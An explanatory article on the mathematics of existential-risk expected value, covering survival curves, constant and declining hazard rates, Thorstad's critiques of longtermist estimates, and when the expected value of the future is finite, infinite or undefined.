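# Infinite expected value and discounting in existential-risk calculations

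## The calculation and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk that would wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its prospects. Longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most, usually argue for work on such risks by way of expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In one line, the calculation is:

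value of an intervention = change in the probability of survival × expected value of the future, given survival

The change in probability is usually tiny, and the value of the future is enormous. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, or about 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, is then worth 10^8 lives. He left out space settlement and minds running on computers, either of which would raise the number of lives by many orders of magnitude.

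The result depends heavily on the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, used antimalarial bednets as their near-term benchmark. A net programme saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compared this with spending $250 billion on health systems, which they assumed would reduce a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction by pandemic over the next century by one per cent in relative terms. With that risk and the price of reducing it held fixed, each $100 saves 200 million lives if the future holds 10^24 lives in expectation, and 200 if it holds 10^18. If it holds 10^14, roughly the number of lives if humanity were confined to Earth for a million years, each $100 saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than bednets do.

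If the value of the future is infinite, an option that gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of survival scores 0.50 × ∞, and one that gives it a 51 per cent chance scores 0.51 × ∞. Both scores equal ∞, as does the score of an option that leaves one chance in a billion. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson 2022) uses the 50 and 51 per cent pair to show how a naive comparison of totals fails. The gain from choosing the second option over the first is undefined, because it is the difference between two infinite totals, ∞ − ∞. The one-line formula obscures this because it gives the gain as 0.01 × ∞, which looks infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson defend rules that do rank the pair, by comparing the options place by place instead of calculating a total for each.

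### Hazard rate, survival curve and expected total value

To find out whether the value of the future is finite, one has to take it apart by time. The hazard rate is the chance of extinction per unit of time, given survival until then. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that humanity still exists at time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level, since nobody comes back from extinction. With hazard rates r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for successive centuries, the chance of reaching the end of century t is

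S(t) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_t)

and in continuous time, with hazard rate h, it is S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

Take an invented civilisation with only four centuries to think about, the last of which it is certain not to complete.

| Century | Hazard rate | Chance of surviving to its end | Chance of ending during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
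| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0.3 |

The expected number of full centuries the civilisation survives is the sum of each possible number weighted by its probability: 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.7. Adding up the survival column gives the same answer, 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7, because each century counts towards the total exactly when the civilisation completes it. If those three probabilities are drawn as bars one century wide, their combined area is the area under the survival curve. In continuous time, this area is an integral, and *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an undated note from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculates life expectancy from the curve in this way. The median lifespan is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. It can be far from the expected lifespan because a long, thin tail adds area without moving the median.

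Expected total value is the same sum with a weight on each century:

V = S(1)v(1) + S(2)v(2) + S(3)v(3) + …

where v(t) is the value that century t would hold if humanity got through it. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, splits v(t) further, into the number of beings alive and the average value of their lives. If every completed century in the example holds ten billion lives worth living, V is 17 billion lives. Lower the first century's hazard from 20 to 19 per cent and V rises by 212.5 million. That is 0.01 × 21.25 billion, and 21.25 billion is the value of the future given that the first century goes well (17 ÷ 0.8). This conditional figure is what the one-line calculation multiplies by.

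The sum assumes, as Sittler states, that population does not depend on how near the end is. He finds this roughly plausible except in the case of space settlement, which could both increase the population and lower the risk. He also warns against a shortcut that he calls, following the philosopher Toby Ord, the trivial model, V = (1 − R)A, where A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R is the total risk that it never does. In the example, if full potential takes more than three centuries to reach, R is 1 and the trivial model values the whole future at zero, even though the expected number of people who will live in it is 17 billion. It is also easy to mistakenly use this century's risk for R, which covers every century. Most of the mathematics in the debate starts instead from what is often called the Simple Model, in which the hazard rate and the value per century are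 constant.

Economists write the sum a little differently. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh used a standard welfare formula with a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Averaging this term over all possible histories gives the survival curve. His formula also includes a discount rate, which gives later welfare less weight and can by itself determine whether the total is finite.

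### What the survival curve leaves out

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes extinction as well as the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. He divides the cases into four classes: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, stagnates permanently before reaching it, reaches it in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it and then ruins its prospects. Only extinction lowers S(t). A permanent worldwide tyranny would leave S(t) unchanged but lower v(t), perhaps below zero. Sittler objects to the phrase "existential risk" because it lumps together changes to different terms of the sum.

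The distinction matters for AI in particular. Greaves and MacAskill describe scenarios in which a superintelligent system takes over and settles the stars in pursuit of its own goals, with a vast workforce of digital minds that may have moral status. Such a future could be as large as any that longtermists hope for. Whether humanity has "survived" in it depends on the definition (Bostrom's "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever the species), and its value depends on how those minds fare. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a narrower definition of catastrophe, which covers only human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The arithmetic above works unchanged under that definition, because value falls to zero at the catastrophe and stays there.

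Risks also differ in how they spread over time. A state risk lasts as long as the situation that creates it. Asteroids are the usual example, because the longer humanity goes without a means of deflecting them, the greater the chance that a large one hits. A transition risk comes once, during a change from one situation to another, and need not depend on how long the change takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives AI as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk.

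On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant state risk makes the survival curve a straight line sloping down, with the slope set by the hazard rate, while a transition risk makes it drop suddenly. If the transition carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction, every later point on the curve is 0.9 times what it would have been. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* points out that the date of the drop makes no difference to the far future so long as the later hazard rate doesn't depend on that date. If the transition would itself lower the state risk, there is a reason to want it sooner, provided that haste doesn't make it more dangerous.

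The one-line calculation suits a transition risk best, because making the transition safer multiplies the probability of surviving to any later date by the same factor. A lasting cut in a state risk changes the slope of the survival curve from then on. A single "change in the probability of survival" can't describe that, so one has to compare the whole curves with and without the cut.

### Three premises

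Multiplying probabilities by sums of value relies on ethical premises. Tarsney and Wilkinson identify these as additivity, impartiality and risk neutrality, and call the combination risk-neutral totalism. Additivity makes the value of an outcome a weighted sum of the values of the lives or events in it. Impartiality gives them all the same weight, wherever and whenever they occur, so a life a million years from now counts as much as one today. Risk neutrality ranks gambles by their expected value, so a one per cent chance of saving a hundred lives is exactly as good as saving one for certain.

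The package is broader than classical utilitarianism. For example, it allows views that give extra weight to the welfare of the badly off, as long as the weighted values are still summed. It also doesn't settle what to work on. In an earlier essay, Bostrom told risk-neutral totalist utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". The research organisation Forethought quotes this passage in *Beyond Existential Risk* and disagrees with it. Forethought argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future have comparable expected value.

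Dropping a premise changes a specific part of the calculation. Someone who discounts future welfare merely because it comes later gives up impartiality and multiplies each v(t) by a weight that shrinks as t increases. A risk-averse person leaves the outcomes unchanged but no longer ranks gambles by their expected value.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject often use "infinite" and "astronomical" interchangeably to describe the value of the future. They use these words for at least four different claims, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

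Someone may mean that the future is literally infinite, either because life goes on forever or because infinitely many lives will exist. Whether it is infinite is largely a question for physics. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that the influential though disputed theory of cosmic inflation implies an infinite universe. They find much weaker grounds for thinking that present actions can affect infinitely much of it, since no signal travels faster than light and the universe seems set to run down into a state that supports no life as we know it. Still, they don't put the chance at zero, because distant descendants might create new universes or find a way to run infinitely many computations. In a naive sum, any chance above zero makes the expected total infinite or undefined. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) describes a related problem, which he called infinitarian paralysis, that arises even without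 uncertainty. If the world already contains infinite good and infinite bad, an act with finite effects changes neither amount, so all such acts come out equal.

A future that is certain to end can also have an infinite expected duration. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that humanity lasts two centuries, a 1/4 chance that it lasts four, a 1/8 chance that it lasts eight, and so on without limit. Each possible duration is finite, but each adds one century to the expected duration (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), and there are infinitely many of them, so the total is infinite. A known latest date for the end of life would make the expected duration finite.

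In the next example, the outcomes alternate between good and bad: a 1/2 chance of value 2, a 1/4 chance of −4, a 1/8 chance of 8, a 1/16 chance of −16, and so on. Their contributions to the expected value are +1, −1, +1, −1 forever. The positive contributions add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), argues that humanity's real prospects plausibly have an undefined expectation of this general kind, even if no outcome of infinite value is possible. This is worse for the calculation than an infinite total, because an infinitely good prospect still ranks above any finite one, whereas expected value alone cannot compare an undefined prospect with anything, including an identical copy of itself.

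The last claim, which Greaves and MacAskill rely on, is that the expected value of the future is finite and very large. Ordinary multiplication works in this case, so a 51 per cent chance of survival has a higher expected value than a 50 per cent chance. The difficulty is that the total depends heavily on remote possibilities. They estimate that a 0.01 per cent credence that biological humanity fills the Milky Way contributes 10^32 lives to the expectation, which makes the contribution of likelier but smaller futures negligible by comparison.

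Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes a passage by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that shows how easily the claims are confused. He thinks the expected value of reducing existential risk is clearly infinite. His fallback is that it is massive in any case, because a 0.01 per cent chance of 10^52 happy people amounts to 10^48 happy people in expectation. The fallback's arithmetic is sound if the total is finite. But if the total is infinite, as he thinks, the 10^48 figure no longer helps, because every rival use of the money that leaves humanity some chance of survival also has an infinite expected total.

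## Constant extinction risk without discounting gives a finite total

If humanity faces a known, constant risk of extinction, the expected value of its future is finite, even if that future has no fixed end and every century counts equally. People often say that the expected value is infinite in this case, but the probability that humanity is still alive falls by the same factor each century, and a sum of terms that shrink like that is finite.

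The proof uses the Simple Model, which Toby Ord first worked out in unpublished notes that Sittler built on. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, David Thorstad (2022) calls it the Ord-Adamczewski model (Sittler has also published under the name Adamczewski).

### Adding up the centuries

Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives and r the constant hazard rate. Nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving t centuries is (1 − r)^t, so the expected total is

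V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying the whole sum by (1 − r) gives the same sum without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves only that term, so V − (1 − r)V = v(1 − r), and

V = v(1 − r)/r

At r = 20%, the centuries contribute 0.8v, 0.64v, 0.512v and so on, which adds up to 4v. Nearly half of this comes from the first three centuries. At 1 per cent the total is 99v and at 0.1 per cent it is 999v. Even at 1 per cent, a formula of Sittler's puts half of humanity's expected duration in the first 69 centuries, so the prospect of lasting a billion years adds practically nothing. (If one also counts the century in which extinction happens, the total is v/r, or 5v at 20 per cent.)

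The factor (1 − r)^t works exactly like a discount factor. An economist who was certain that humanity would survive, but who discounted welfare by 25 per cent a century, would divide the value of century t by 1.25^t, which is the same as multiplying it by 0.8^t. The equivalent annual rate is about 0.22 per cent. This is far below the several per cent that economists commonly use, but it still reduces the value of an endless future to that of four centuries. Weighting future welfare by the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it is called extinction discounting. It does not require pure time preference, the view that the same welfare matters less merely because it comes later. It also differs in practice, because people can act to reduce r.

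Whether the risk is constant is an empirical question. Sittler's case for constant risk borrows Bostrom's image of an urn of possible technologies. Humanity keeps drawing balls from the urn, and a black ball is a technology that destroys whoever discovers it. If the urn never runs out, every century of new draws carries some risk, however well people have learned to handle earlier technologies.

### The value of cutting this century's risk

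Suppose people today can change only this century's risk, r₁, and the risk in every later century stays at r. Given that humanity gets through this century, the future is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The expected total is therefore

V = (1 − r₁) × v/r

Lowering r₁ by an absolute amount d adds dv/r. If r₁ starts equal to r, cutting it by a fraction f means d = fr, so the gain is fv.

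Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half the value of a century, or 0.5v, whatever the risk was. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving it removes ten percentage points, and the future after this century is worth 5v if humanity survives. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it removes one point and that future is worth 50v, so the gain is still 0.5v. A lower risk makes the future worth more but leaves less risk to remove, and the two effects cancel. Sittler quotes Ord's remark about high and low risk that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes". Eliminating this century's risk gains v, which is the most that any reduction in it can gain.

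If cuts are measured in absolute terms, a one-point cut is worth less when the risk is high. Going from 20 to 19 per cent is worth 0.05v, while going from 2 to 1 per cent is worth 0.5v. The most a cut can be worth stays the same, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. Sittler prefers fractional cuts because the last few percentage points of a risk are probably the hardest to remove.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses this algebra to challenge two beliefs that longtermists often hold together. The first, existential risk pessimism, is that the risk this century is very high, and he uses 20 per cent as a round figure. (Ord puts it at one in six, and participants in a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100.) The second, the astronomical value thesis, is that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value.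 In the Simple Model, pessimism does not support the thesis if the cut in risk is relative, and counts against it if the cut is absolute. Most people would expect pessimism to support the thesis, because people usually do more about a likely threat than an unlikely one.

In his example, an action that reduces this century's risk by a trillionth of its level is worth a trillionth of a century. If a century holds ten billion lives, that is a hundredth of a life, and lifting a few people out of poverty may well do more good.

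Larger cuts in risk compare better with bednets. At $4,000 per life saved, $250 billion spent on bednets would save 62.5 million lives, if net programmes could absorb that much money. With ten billion lives per century, spending the same sum on reducing risk would match this if it cut the century's total risk by 0.625 per cent of its level. A cut of that size is not implausible, and Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today. He disputes the argument that a tiny cut automatically beats other uses of the money because the future is so big.

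Effects that last longer raise the ceiling, though less than one might expect. By the calculations in *High risk, low reward*, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth Nv. A cut by the fraction f in every century for ever is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

At r = 20%, a permanent 10% cut in risk is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. The value grows without limit only as f approaches 1. Permanently eliminating extinction risk would therefore be infinitely valuable in the model, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

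In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Arvo Muñoz Morán calculates how the value of reducing existential risk depends on how long the reduction lasts. With constant risk and value, cutting the existing risk by 0.01 per cent is worth about 0.005 years of the present world's value if the effect lasts 50 years, and 0.044 years if it lasts 2,000. Making the effect last 40 times as long increases its value only about ninefold, because humanity may well be extinct by the later years. He suspects that few real interventions keep their effect for more than 50 years.

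### Growth that outruns the risk

So far every century has had the same value. Later centuries could hold more people with better lives, and this can raise the total enormously. Suppose century t is worth v multiplied by t, t² or t³. The table gives the expected total at 20 per cent risk and, for three levels of risk, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The gains when value grows are Thorstad's figures, and the rest follow from his formulas.

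| Value of century t | Total at r = 20% | Gain at r = 20% | Gain at r = 2% | Gain at r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 4v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| tv | 20v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| t²v | 180v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| t³v | 2,420v | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

All these totals are finite. Each term of the sum equals the one before it multiplied by the growth factor in value and by (1 − r). With cubic growth, value multiplies by eight between the first century and the second, but by only about 1.03 between the hundredth and the next, and this factor keeps falling towards 1. The ratio between successive terms therefore falls towards 1 − r, which is below 1. At r = 20%, the contributions rise until the thirteenth century, which adds about 121v, and then shrink for ever. Muñoz Morán uses the ratio test, a standard check on infinite sums, to prove that the total is finite for any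 power of t, even if the risk varies, so long as the risk settles at some level above zero.

Growth by a fixed percentage is the exception. If value grows by a fraction g every century, the ratio between successive terms is always (1 − r)(1 + g), and the total is finite only when

(1 − r)(1 + g) < 1

At r = 20%, the total is finite only if the value of each century grows by less than 25 per cent a century, which is also the equivalent discount rate. The total is 24v with growth of 20 per cent, 124v at 24 per cent and 1,249v at 24.9 per cent. At 25 per cent, every century contributes exactly v, so the sum grows without limit and the value of a cut in risk is undefined.

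Growth of 25 per cent a century is only about 0.22 per cent a year. The world's population has recently grown much faster, and Sittler points out that it more than tripled in a century. If that growth went on for ever, the total would be finite only if the hazard rate exceeded two-thirds per century. The condition therefore does little to rule out an infinite total, unless there is some reason to think that growth by a fixed percentage must stop.

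Thorstad argues that growth must eventually level off. He calculates that if income per person grew from today's $12,000 at a forecast rate of 2.1 per cent a year, it would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries. He also distinguishes income from welfare, since Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad but presumably not a million times better off. If growth continues for a long time and then levels off, the total is again finite, although it may be huge.

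Sittler gives a physical reason to expect at most cubic growth in value. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilisation spreading from Earth fits inside a sphere with a radius of t light years. The volume of that sphere, and roughly the number of stars in it, grows with the cube of t. If a given volume can support only a limited amount of value, the value of a century can't grow faster than t³ in the long run.

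The speed of light limits the volume a civilisation can reach, but the cap on value per unit of volume is a further assumption. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) imagines a technology that doubles the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy, which he thinks possible but wouldn't bet on. If it worked without limit in an ever-expanding civilisation, the total would be infinite under any constant extinction risk below 100 per cent.

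Cubic growth also weakens Thorstad's conclusion more than his other cases do. At 20 per cent risk, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 60 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. At ten billion lives per century, that is about 600 billion lives. But this depends heavily on expansion starting early. At that level of risk, humanity has only an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries, so it would probably go extinct before an expansion that was due to start after a millennium. The table gives far more support to someone who thinks the risk is low. Thorstad's main conclusion is that pessimism about the risk conflicts with the claim that reducing it has astronomical value. He thinks the best way to reconcile them is the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level.

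Value per century might also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At most 20 to 30 billion more people would then be born, even if nothing ever causes extinction. This makes g negative in the growth condition, so the total is finite even when r is zero.

### Cumulative risk and background risk

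In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (*Ethics*, 2024), Thorstad applies this kind of arithmetic to longtermists' published estimates and argues that three errors inflate them. One is treating the future population as fixed and large, and the other two concern risk. The working-paper version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), sets out the calculations.

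Thorstad begins with Bostrom's claim that a cut of 10^−8 in the risk is worth 10^8 lives over the next billion years. The claim holds for cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in the whole period. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving all ten million centuries is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach 10^−8, r must be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 20 per cent that pessimists estimate. A tiny cut in cumulative risk would therefore require an enormous cut in the risk of each century, including centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

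Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading rather than false, which seems right. With Bostrom's billion lives per century and a 20 per cent risk of extinction in each later century, the future beyond this century is worth five billion lives, so the same cut of 10^−8 in this century's risk alone saves 50 lives in expectation. The whole difference between 50 and Bostrom's 100 million comes from the assumptions about later centuries. His figure would be right if humanity were certain to last a billion years after surviving this century.

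The other error is to leave out background risk, the dangers that an intervention doesn't affect. If biological catastrophe has a chance b per century and the total risk is r, cutting the biological part by a fraction f for one century lowers the total risk that century by fb. In the Simple Model this is worth fv × b/r. The value is proportional to biological risk's share of the total, so other risks make reducing biological risk less valuable.

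Thorstad recomputes a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would reduce biological risk by a relative 1 per cent. They assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years unless there was a biological catastrophe. In the most favourable of their cases, with a 2 per cent chance of such a catastrophe per century, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to $50 if the programme lowers biological risk in every century, and to $250 if it does so only in this century. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so the programme is less cost-effective than those charities only in this last case.

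But the answer depends on r. In the same model, with a total risk of 1 per cent a century, the version of the programme that works only this century costs at most $50 per year of life, so it is again more cost-effective than the charities.

David Mathers (2025) asked the EA Forum how longtermists answer these criticisms in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. The published replies mostly dispute the assumed level of risk rather than the algebra. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk might be much lower than he assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent a century, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the expected total rises from about 9.5 centuries to about 100. This makes a cut of fixed absolute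 size in one particular danger about ten times as valuable, but a relative cut in the total risk is still worth fv.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that Thorstad's points lower the estimates but argues that they don't lower them enough. Suppose, he says, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a state of almost no extinction risk is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity, if it survives the threat at hand, lives to reach that state. The value of averting the threat then falls by a factor of 100, which is trivial if the future could hold 10^52 people. Here he is averaging over different views of the future rather than assuming a known constant r, so his reply doesn't change the result for a known r. In a comment on his post, mhendric objected that the case for reducing technological risk then also requires people to believe that some technology will be powerful enough to remove nearly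 all the other risks. mhendric thinks many funders would find that version much less attractive.

In another discussion, Mathers suggested how the risk might fall without any such technology. Most dangers other than AI threaten a civilisation on a single planet, but few could reach many scattered colonies at once, because nothing travels faster than light. He thought that with about 60 colonies, the risk might be below 1 in 100,000 per century. At exactly 1 in 100,000, the Simple Model gives 99,999v instead of 4v. Mathers still had some sympathy with Thorstad's more general complaint that if people keep finding ways these estimates could be wildly wrong, at some point they should stop trusting the estimates.

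## How a falling or uncertain extinction rate makes the expected total infinite

The Simple Model gives a finite total because its extinction risk is constant and known. If the risk keeps falling, or if it is constant but nobody knows how low it is, the expected total can be infinite, even for a civilisation that is certain to die out eventually. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives both cases as reasons why economists can't avoid infinite totals just by assuming that the future will end.

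### A known rate that keeps falling

Suppose the hazard rate is c/t per year, where c is a constant and t counts the years from a date 1,000 years ago, so that today is t = 1,000. With c = 1, the risk is 0.1 per cent a year today and a tenth of that 9,000 years from now. The chance of surviving from today until t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₁₀₀₀ᵗ c/s ds) = (1,000/t)^c

In the long run, the survival curve falls as t to the power −c, far more slowly than under any constant risk. For c above 1, the expected number of years humanity has left is 1,000/(c − 1), which is 1,000 years at c = 2, 10,000 at c = 1.1 and 100,000 at c = 1.01. For c = 1 or less, the expected number is infinite.

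Humanity is still certain to die out eventually, because its chance of surviving to time t, (1,000/t)^c, shrinks to zero for any positive c. With c = 1, it has an even chance of dying out within the next 1,000 years and only a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching t = 1,000,000. But each tenfold stretch of time adds the same amount to the expected duration, so the total is infinite. For example, the periods from t = 1,000 to t = 10,000 and from t = 10,000 to t = 100,000 each add about 2,300 years.

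Ord mentions a series of hazards with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first n is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(n + 1). If one hazard arrives each century, the expected number of completed centuries is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

A risk that falls faster can leave some chance of surviving for ever. If all future hazards add up to a finite number H, the chance of never going extinct is exp(−H). For example, a risk of 0.1 per cent a year that halves every 1,000 years adds up to about 1.44, which leaves a 24 per cent chance. The expected duration is again infinite, this time because some possible futures go on for ever.

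The time of perils hypothesis doesn't produce either result by itself, because the expected duration is finite if the risk drops to a low level above zero and stays there.

### A constant rate that nobody knows

Few people would claim to know that extinction risk follows a schedule like c/t. Being unsure of a constant rate is much more common, and it can also make the expected total infinite.

Suppose someone gives equal credence to an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year and one of 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million. Humanity lasts 1,000 years on average under the first hypothesis and a million under the second, so the expected duration is the average of the two, about 500,000 years. Averaging the rates first gives about 0.05 per cent a year and an expected duration of about 2,000 years. This is too low because it treats the risk as known to be 0.05 per cent, a rate this person has ruled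 out.

The correct calculation averages the survival curves. The table shows how the average changes over time. The last column gives the annual risk at each date for a civilisation that has survived until then, as estimated by someone who started with these credences.

| Years from now | Chance of surviving until then | Credence in the high rate, given survival | Annual risk, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
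| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 27% | 0.027% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.7% | 0.0008% |
| 10,000 | 49.5% | 0.005% | 0.0001% |

The estimated risk falls by a factor of almost 500, even though neither possible rate changes, because survival is evidence about the rate. A civilisation that faced a risk of 0.1 per cent a year would almost certainly be extinct after 10,000 years, so people still alive then could be nearly sure that the rate was the low one.

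The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), which asks how to value a benefit that arrives centuries from now when nobody knows what interest rates will be. At a constant rate r, a dollar at time t is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Weitzman's central point was that one should average these discount factors over the possible scenarios, not the rates. The single rate that matches the averaged factors at time t is a weighted average of the possible rates, with each scenario weighted by its probability times its discount factor. The discount factors of the high-rate scenarios shrink fastest, so nearly all the weight eventually falls on the lowest rate. If the rate in each scenario is constant, the matching rate falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the possible rates,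 so it falls faster when they differ more.

The chance of survival works like a discount factor, so the same mathematics applies to extinction, with the credences in the table's third column as the weights. Freeman, Groom and Pizer write that the UK and France have adopted declining discount rates, and they trace the idea to Weitzman's work.

The total can stay finite even if the rate declines. It does in the two-rate example, because the risk can't be lower than one in a million a year. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper that used two centuries of American interest rates, adds the condition that today's uncertainty must be about something that stays much the same over time. If chance picked a new extinction rate every century, surviving one century would be no evidence about the rate in the next. With a fresh draw each century from anywhere between 0 and 0.1 per cent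 a year, humanity would last about 2,017 years on average, almost exactly what the averaged rate gives.

### Credence that reaches down to zero

Now suppose that the rate is constant and could lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum K, with credence spread evenly over that range. Averaging the survival curves gives

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−rt) dr = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

Once t is much larger than 1/K, the exponential term is negligible and the curve is close to 1/(Kt). A known hazard of 1/t produces the same shape, so the area under the curve is infinite. Averaging the expected durations directly gives the same result. At any rate r above 0, the expected duration is 1/r, which is finite, but the average of 1/r over an interval that reaches down to 0 is infinite.

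If the chance of extinction per century could be anything from 0 to 1, with credence spread evenly, the chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1). Someone with these credences would put the risk at 1/2 in the first century and, if humanity survives that long, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third. These are the same hazards as in Ord's series, and they follow from Laplace's rule of succession for estimating an unknown chance from a run of identical results.

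The gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for positive quantities, shows how much depends on credence close to zero. It has a shape parameter a and a second parameter b, and its mean is a/b. Near zero, the density of credence is proportional to r^(a−1). It thins out to nothing if a is above 1, levels off if a is 1, and rises without limit if a is below 1. Averaging the survival curves gives

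S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a

The expected duration is b/(a − 1) years when a is above 1, and infinite when a is 1 or less. The risk at time t, given survival until then, is a/(b + t). Someone who thinks the rate is constant but unknown can therefore predict the same survival curve as someone who is certain that it falls as c/t, with a in place of c.

### Cutting off the future

The infinity comes entirely from the very distant future, so it is worth checking how much of the total remains if there is a latest possible date. A billion years is Bostrom's figure for how long the Earth stays habitable. A more generous limit is 10^14 years, when the last stars should burn out. If credence is even between 0 and 0.1 per cent a year, the expected duration up to a cut-off T is very nearly

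(ln(KT) + 0.577)/K

This comes to about 14,400 years with a cut-off at a billion years and about 25,900 with a cut-off at 10^14 years. Making the cut-off 100,000 times later less than doubles the result, because each tenfold increase adds only about 2,300 years. A cut-off at 10^100 years gives about 224,000. Ord puts the duration without a cut-off on the order of log(ω) years, where ω is an infinite number in the system he proposes for such sums.

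Cutting off the lowest rates has a similar effect. Only one part in 100 billion of the credence lies on rates below 10^−14 a year, but discarding it reduces the expected duration from infinity to about 25,300 years.

Suppose humanity faces a one-off danger, followed by this uncertain future if it survives, and each later year is worth as much as this one. Reducing the danger by one percentage point is then worth 144 or 259 years of the present world's value, depending on the cut-off. If the later risk were known to be 0.05 per cent, the same reduction would be worth 20 years. Uncertainty therefore raises the value roughly 7 to 13 times. Simply calling the value "infinite" would hide how moderate the effect can be.

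But that reassurance depends on the even spread of credence. The next table lists the expected duration in years for that spread and for other distributions with the same mean, 0.05 per cent a year.

| Credence about the annual rate | Cut-off at a billion years | Cut-off at 10^14 years | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.05% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
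| Even between 0 and 0.1% | 14,400 | 25,900 | infinite |
| Gamma, shape 1 | 26,200 | 49,300 | infinite |
| Gamma, shape ½ | 2 million | 632 million | infinite |

In the last row, credence is concentrated near an extinction rate of zero, and the expected duration grows with the square root of the cut-off. A finite cut-off keeps the expected duration finite but also largely determines its value. The expected duration is even more sensitive to the cut-off if there is some chance of surviving for ever. If someone puts that chance at 5 per cent, the expected duration is at least 5 per cent of the cut-off, or 50 million years for a cut-off of a billion years.

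### Value that grows with time

The logarithmic growth also depends on each year having the same value. If credence is spread evenly over extinction rates down to zero, the chance of surviving to year t falls roughly as 1/t. If the value of each year grows in proportion to t, every distant year then adds the same amount to the expected total, so moving the cut-off from a billion to 10^14 years multiplies the total by about 100,000. If value grows as the cube of t, as is usually assumed for a civilisation that spreads through space, the same change multiplies the total by about 10^15.

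If the extinction rate is a known constant r, the expected total is proportional to 1/r when value is constant and to 1/r⁴ when value grows as t³. In the second case, cutting the rate to a tenth makes the future 10,000 times as valuable. The average over possible rates is then finite only if credence falls faster than the value of the future rises as the rates get smaller. For a gamma distribution, this requires a shape parameter above 4, which means the probability that the true rate is below some small value must fall by a factor of more than 10,000 each time that value is divided by ten. Very few people have such definite views about extinction risk.

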